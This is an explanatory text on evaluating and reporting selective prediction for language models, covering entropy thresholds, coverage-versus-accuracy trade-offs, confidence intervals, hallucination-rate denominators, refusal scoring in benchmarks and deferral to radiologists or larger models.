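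Group thresholds protect against changes in the groups' proportions, but not against harder questions within a group, a new model or a new prompt. Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step but kept the threshold from the ordinary prompt. The error rate among answered questions rose to 20.3%, twice the limit. Recalibration lowered it to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.

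Grading errors in the calibration set also affect the threshold. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the grades at random, Qwen's coverage with a single threshold fell from 84.9% to 56.6%, and with 10% flipped it fell to 8.5%. Most of the confident answers were right, so the flips mainly marked right answers as wrong, which made the method stricter. Correlated errors can instead make the threshold too loose, as when a grader accepts confidently wrong answers, and the calculation will not reveal the problem.

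### Small retained sets

A strict filter may leave too few answers to estimate accuracy well. On RadDataset, GPT-4o answered 29 of 206 questions at a threshold of 0.3 and got 14 right. The 95% confidence interval for this 48.3% accuracy runs from about 31% to 66%, which includes the unfiltered accuracy of 34.0%. Over both datasets, GPT-4o got 255 of 334 right, and the interval is narrower, from 72% to 81%.

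Low error rates are especially hard to establish. If the true error rate were 5%, a sample of 58 answers would contain no errors 5.1% of the time, and a sample of 59 would contain none 4.8% of the time. An operator therefore needs at least 59 retained answers, all correct, to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. The table gives the number needed for other error rates and for samples that include some wrong answers.

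| Wrong answers found | To show an error rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The table counts answers given, so an evaluator has to ask more questions when coverage is low. At GPT-4o's 14% coverage on RadDataset, collecting 59 answers would take about 420 questions. The table's figures also hold only if the operator fixed the threshold and the number of questions beforehand. Someone who keeps adding questions until the results look good enough will pass too often.

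### What a significant gain establishes

Wienholt and colleagues tested 12 gains by resampling the questions 100,000 times. They counted a gain as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05/12, or about 0.004, which limits the chance of any false positive among the 12 to about 5%. Eleven gains met this standard.

Accuracy rises only if the model does worse on the refused questions than on the rest, so a significant gain is evidence that entropy and correctness are associated among questions like those in the test. The association may come entirely from differences between kinds of question. GPT-4.1's gain of 12.9 points on VQA-Med had a p-value below 0.001, although nearly all of it came from a shift toward easier kinds of question.

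Significance also depends on the number of questions, so it is a poor guide to how useful a filter is. On RadDataset at a threshold of 0.6, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by only 3.5 points (p = 0.001), and 62% of the answers it still gave were wrong. At a threshold of 0.3 on the same dataset, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 14.3 points, but with only 29 answers the gain was not significant (p = 0.100). The interval for that gain runs from −2.7 to 31.5 points, so the data are compatible with both no benefit and a very large one.

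Resampling the questions accounts for random variation in which questions the test contains. It does not correct biased grades, and it keeps each question's entropy fixed, although a fresh set of 15 samples would move some questions across the threshold. Evaluators can measure the effect of these shifts by drawing the samples again and recalculating coverage and accuracy.

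## How to report coverage with accuracy

Wienholt and colleagues summarise their GPT-4o result as a rise in accuracy from 51.7% to 76.3% "while answering fewer questions". They add in the abstract that 334 of the 706 questions remained. The trade-off is clearer per 100 questions asked. Without the filter, GPT-4o gives 52 right answers and 48 wrong ones. With a threshold of 0.3, it gives 36 right answers and 11 wrong ones, and leaves 53 questions unanswered. The filter removes 37 wrong answers but also 16 right ones.

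### A minimum report

Readers can calculate most of what they need from four counts: right answers given, wrong answers given, right answers withheld and wrong answers withheld. The table gives a minimum report for GPT-4o, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Item | GPT-4o, DSE at most 0.3 |
|---|---|
| Questions asked | 706 |
| Right / wrong answers given | 255 / 79 |
| Right / wrong answers withheld | 110 / 262 |
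| Coverage | 47.3% (44% to 51%) |
| Full accuracy | 51.7% (48% to 55%) |
| Retained accuracy | 76.3% (72% to 81%) |
| Refused accuracy | 29.6% (25% to 34%) |
| Undetected error rate | 11.2% (9% to 14%) |
| Other points on the risk–coverage curve | 34.1% error at 70.7% coverage, 48.3% at 100% |
| How the threshold was set | A quarter of the maximum entropy, without reference to accuracy |
| What happened to refused questions | Not studied |

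The report should also give the number of samples, the temperature, the base of the logarithm and the clustering model, because a threshold is hard to interpret without them. If people will be waiting for the answers, it should include the delay too. Wienholt and colleagues estimate about 6 seconds per question when the calls run in parallel, twice as long as a single call to GPT-4o.

Coverage and accuracy also need a breakdown by kind of question.

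| Category | Questions answered | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scan | 114 of 125 | 91% | 96 | 18 | 6 |
| Plane | 105 of 125 | 84% | 83 | 22 | 6 |
| Organ | 75 of 125 | 60% | 58 | 17 | 29 |
| Abnormality | 11 of 125 | 9% | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| Angiography | 8 of 26 | 31% | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| CT | 5 of 60 | 8% | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| MR | 10 of 60 | 17% | 3 | 7 | 14 |
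| Radiography | 6 of 60 | 10% | 4 | 2 | 15 |

The overall coverage of 47% is a poor guide to coverage in any one of these categories. A hospital wanting help with CT diagnoses would get an answer to one question in twelve. Counts are safer than percentages in the small rows, because "67% accuracy on radiographs" would describe four right answers out of six.

### Three denominators for the same errors

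GPT-4o gives 79 wrong answers at a threshold of 0.3. Writers divide a count like this by one of three totals, and sometimes call the result an error rate or a hallucination rate whichever total they used.

| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-4o, no filter | GPT-4o, 0.3 | GPT-4.1, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 48.3% | 23.7% | 31.7% |
| Questions asked | 48.3% | 11.2% | 22.4% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 100% | 17.5% | 43.3% |

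The error rate among answers given matters to someone who already has an answer. Traub and colleagues suggest using it to tell a patient how likely an accepted prediction is to be wrong. To compare methods across many thresholds, they use errors as a share of all questions asked, including any the system refuses. An operator is responsible for refused questions too and so needs both figures. Neither is enough alone because, as *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes, a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors.

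The share of questions not answered correctly describes what a system does when it lacks the right answer. The best-known example is the "hallucination rate" on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the hallucination rate is

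incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

In November 2026 this rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rate is a share of the questions a model does not answer correctly, so these figures do not mean that more than half of the models' answers were wrong. On the results page for the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model, and its right answers exceed its wrong ones by 67 per 100 questions. It must therefore give about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, which is about 13% of the answers it gives, if partial answers are left out, but about 57% of the 21 questions it does not answer correctly.

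Two very different models can have the same hallucination rate. A model with 90 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 4 refusals has a rate of 60%, and so does one with 20 right answers, 48 wrong ones and 32 refusals. Yet about 6% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with 71% of the second's. A low rate also does not require much knowledge. The lowest rates on the results page are 4%, for two of Google's Gemini 4 models, but the next lowest is 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

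The rate rises when a model replaces a refusal with a right answer, because the denominator shrinks. If Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answered one more question in 100 that it now refuses, its rate would rise from 57% (12/21) to 60% (12/20). In its overall ranking of models, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and "non-hallucination" a weight of 5%. If non-hallucination is 100% minus the rate, the extra right answer would add 0.10 points to the overall score through accuracy and subtract 0.14 through non-hallucination.

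A fall in the rate is an improvement if accuracy doesn't also fall. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy, so wrong answers per question asked must have fallen by at least 45%.

Readers can often spot a mislabelled denominator by adding the percentages. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It then reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which would add up to 142% of the answers. The correct denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, so it was wrong on 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40 questions in 100. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, close to the published net score of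 13.

### What a wrong answer costs

To decide whether a filter is worthwhile, an operator has to say how bad a wrong answer is compared with a refusal. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it scores p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is above zero, the score for refusing, when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, λ is 1 and the system should answer when its answer is more likely right than wrong. If the harm is four times the good, the answer's probability of being right should be above 80%, and if it is nine times the good, above 90%.

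The same rule applies to a batch of questions, with the batch's accuracy in place of p, so a filter improves the total score exactly when refused accuracy is below the cutoff. For GPT-4o at a threshold of 0.3, refused accuracy is 29.6%, so the filter improves the score when λ is above 110/262, or 0.42. For GPT-4.1, refused accuracy is 22.2%, and the filter improves the score when λ is above 46/161, or 0.29. Most people would put the harm of a wrong medical answer well above either figure.

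But a filter that beats an unfiltered model might still do worse than a looser filter. GPT-4o was right on 44.8% of the questions that pass at a threshold of 0.6 and fail at 0.3, so refusing those too raises its score only when λ is above 0.81. When λ is 0.5, GPT-4o's score on the 706 questions is about 195 points without a filter, 216 with a threshold of 0.3 and 244 with a threshold of 0.6.

Once the cutoff rises above retained accuracy, refusing every question scores better, because the answers that pass the filter lower the score on average. For GPT-4o at 0.3, this happens when λ exceeds 255/79, or about 3.23. The next table gives the best choice among the published settings of both models.

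| λ | Cutoff λ/(1 + λ) | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.13 | Below 11% | GPT-4.1, no filter |
| 0.13 to 0.41 | 11% to 29% | GPT-4.1, 0.6 |
| 0.41 to 1.09 | 29% to 52% | GPT-4.1, 0.3 |
| 1.09 to 3.23 | 52% to 76% | GPT-4o, 0.3 |
| Above 3.23 | Above 76% | Refuse every question |

Filtered GPT-4o is more accurate on its retained questions than filtered GPT-4.1, but it is the better choice only when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 1.09 times the credit for a right one. A stricter threshold for GPT-4.1 might remove even this advantage.

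Someone who thinks a wrong diagnosis does ten times as much harm as a right one does good would not choose any of these as a single setting for all questions. Wienholt and colleagues recommend the stricter threshold for diagnostic decision support, but they describe their work as a proof of concept that does not establish practical operating points for clinics. Using a single λ for all questions is also a simplification, since a mistake about the plane of an image is probably less serious than a missed abnormality. On abnormality questions, GPT-4o gave 4 right and 7 wrong answers, which produce a positive score only if λ is below 0.57.

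### How benchmarks score refusals

A benchmark, or standard set of test questions, that counts only right answers sets the penalty λ to zero, so any guess with a chance of being right scores higher on average than a refusal. On multiple-choice questions with k options, a penalty of 1/(k − 1) for each wrong answer, or a third of a point with four options, gives blind guessing an average score of zero.

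SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its summary measure, the F-score, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. This simplifies to

F = 2 × right answers / (questions asked + questions attempted).

One more answer raises F if its chance of being right is more than half the current F. This cutoff can therefore never exceed 50%, and it is lower for weaker systems. The 0.3 filter lowers F from 51.7% to 49.0% for GPT-4o and raises it from 54.8% to 56.6% for GPT-4.1. Because the cutoff depends on the system being tested, F is hard to defend as a measure of how bad errors are.

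An alternative is a fixed penalty for wrong answers, which Jackson and colleagues credit to the SimpleQA paper. AA-Omniscience sets this penalty, λ, to 1, so its net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, per 100 questions. Partially correct answers and refusals score zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that refused every question would have scored zero and placed fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025. By late 2026 the leading score was 67, so this is less of a concern at the top of the ranking.

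Other benchmarks now offer refusal as an explicit choice. The Artificial Analysis Decision Index includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, with an added option to decline. Designers should tell the model what penalty their benchmark uses, because a sensible decision to refuse depends on it. Publishing the separate counts also lets readers apply their own λ.

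### Reporting a few operating points

The area measures used to compare uncertainty scores do not show what error rate or coverage to expect at a particular setting. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) reports them alongside four operating points: the error rate at 80% and 50% coverage, and the highest coverage with an error rate of at most 20% or 10%. The experiments compare ways of scoring confidence on multiple-choice questions. In self-verification, the model judges whether its own answer is correct, and the score is the probability it gives to "True". LL-SUM, which takes less compute, uses the total probability the model gives to each option's text. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions.

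| | Self-verification | LL-SUM |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.886 | 0.753 |
| Error rate at 80% coverage | 27.1% | 23.5% |
| Error rate at 50% coverage | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| Coverage with at most 20% error | 66.6% | 67.9% |
| Coverage with at most 10% error | 46.3% | 33.4% |

An operator who has to answer 80% of questions should prefer LL-SUM, despite its much lower AUROC. An operator who can tolerate at most 10% error should prefer self-verification, which answers 13 more questions per 100.

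Full accuracy explains part of this. Self-verification scores answers chosen by a different rule, and 60.2% of those answers are right. Even a perfect filter on them would have an error rate of 24.8% at 80% coverage, so self-verification's 27.1% is close to the best possible. LL-SUM has a lower error rate at that coverage, 23.5%, because it also chooses the answers and its choices are more accurate. That rate implies that it is right on at least 61.2% of all questions. Better filtering alone could not produce LL-SUM's full advantage at 80% coverage, and readers can see this only if a report gives both full accuracies.

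Phalod read these points off the curve for the test questions, so the two coverage figures are probably slightly too high. None of the points has a confidence interval.

### Inconclusive results in medical tests

Medical researchers face the same reporting problem when a test gives no clear result, for instance because a patient moved during a scan. Under STARD, the main reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy, researchers should state how they handled these indeterminate results. The choice can considerably change how good a test appears.

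Suppose 100 people with a disease and 100 without it take a test. Among those with the disease, 80 test positive, 5 test negative and 15 get inconclusive results. Among those without it, 4 test positive, 76 test negative and 20 get inconclusive results. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

| Inconclusive results | Sensitivity | Specificity |
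|---|---|---|
| Left out | 94% | 95% |
| Treated as positive | 95% | 76% |
| Treated as negative | 80% | 96% |
| Counted as errors | 80% | 76% |

Retained accuracy corresponds to the first row. The last row follows intention to diagnose, which keeps every patient in the analysis and counts an inconclusive result against the test. The equivalent figure for GPT-4o at 0.3 is 36.1%, the share of all questions that it answered correctly. That figure is too harsh if a radiologist reviews the refused questions, just as the last row is too harsh if doctors repeat every inconclusive test. The middle rows show the results when doctors follow a fixed policy, such as referring every inconclusive case for more tests. If a study reports all the counts, readers can choose the row that matches their own clinic.

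Medical studies also report missed disease and false alarms separately, which a single error rate combines. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) trained two small image models to sort 917 images of cervical cells into normal and abnormal. They compared the better model with an average of both, assuming a specialist would examine the least certain cases. The average was much better at ranking its errors as uncertain. Starting with the most certain images, it could classify 72.8% before making an error, against 18.3% for the single model. But when every image was classified, the average missed 14 abnormal cells and the single model missed 10.

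Coverage with no errors is an unstable figure because it depends entirely on where the most confident error ranks. Relabelling one image could change it by tens of percentage points. Neither the coverage nor the number of missed cells would carry over to a clinic, because about 74% of the images in this set are abnormal, while most slides in a screening programme are normal.

### What happens to refused questions

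If someone else answers the refused questions, the accuracy of the whole arrangement is

c·K + (1 − c)·H,

where c is coverage, K is retained accuracy and H is the accuracy of whoever takes over. With GPT-4o at 0.3 and a radiologist who is right on 80% of the refused questions, 36 + 42 = 78 questions in 100 end with a right answer. If the same radiologist would also be right on 80% of the questions GPT-4o keeps, working alone would give 80. The filter would then save the radiologist 47 questions in 100 and cost 2 right answers. An evaluator should therefore compare the combined system with the person alone as well as with the model alone.

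H can also guide the choice of λ. If a refusal leads to a right answer 80% of the time and has no other downside, the system should answer only when its own chance of being right is above 80%, which corresponds to a λ of 4. Refusals also take up a radiologist's time, which lowers the cutoff.

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small models to decide, before attempting a mathematics problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a larger model, Qwen3-235B. They measured the whole system, including the larger model.

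| Accuracy | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 60% | 69% |
| Same number of problems passed on at random | 65% | 72% |
| Problems passed on by the trained small model | 73% | 80% |
| Large model alone | 86% | 86% |

The random comparison shows that 5 of the 13 points gained with the smaller model come from using the large model more often, and 8 come from choosing the right problems to send to it. Sending everything to the large model is still more accurate, so the reason to use this arrangement is its lower cost.

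The same experiments show that coverage can look right even when the individual decisions are poor. One version of Qwen3-4B attempted 82.4% of the problems itself, close to the 81.8% it was able to solve. But only 79.0% of its decisions about whether to attempt a problem were correct, fewer than if it had attempted every problem.

A person's accuracy is harder to predict than a larger model's. Refused questions tend to be harder, so a radiologist's usual accuracy may overestimate H. H may also depend on whether the radiologist sees the withheld answer or only a notice that the system refused. Wienholt and colleagues leave open whether frequent refusals would increase clinicians' trust or make the system impractical, and whether clinicians would rely too heavily on the answers it does give. They call for prospective user studies, which would need to record the time people spend on refused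 questions and the errors they make on both refused and answered questions.
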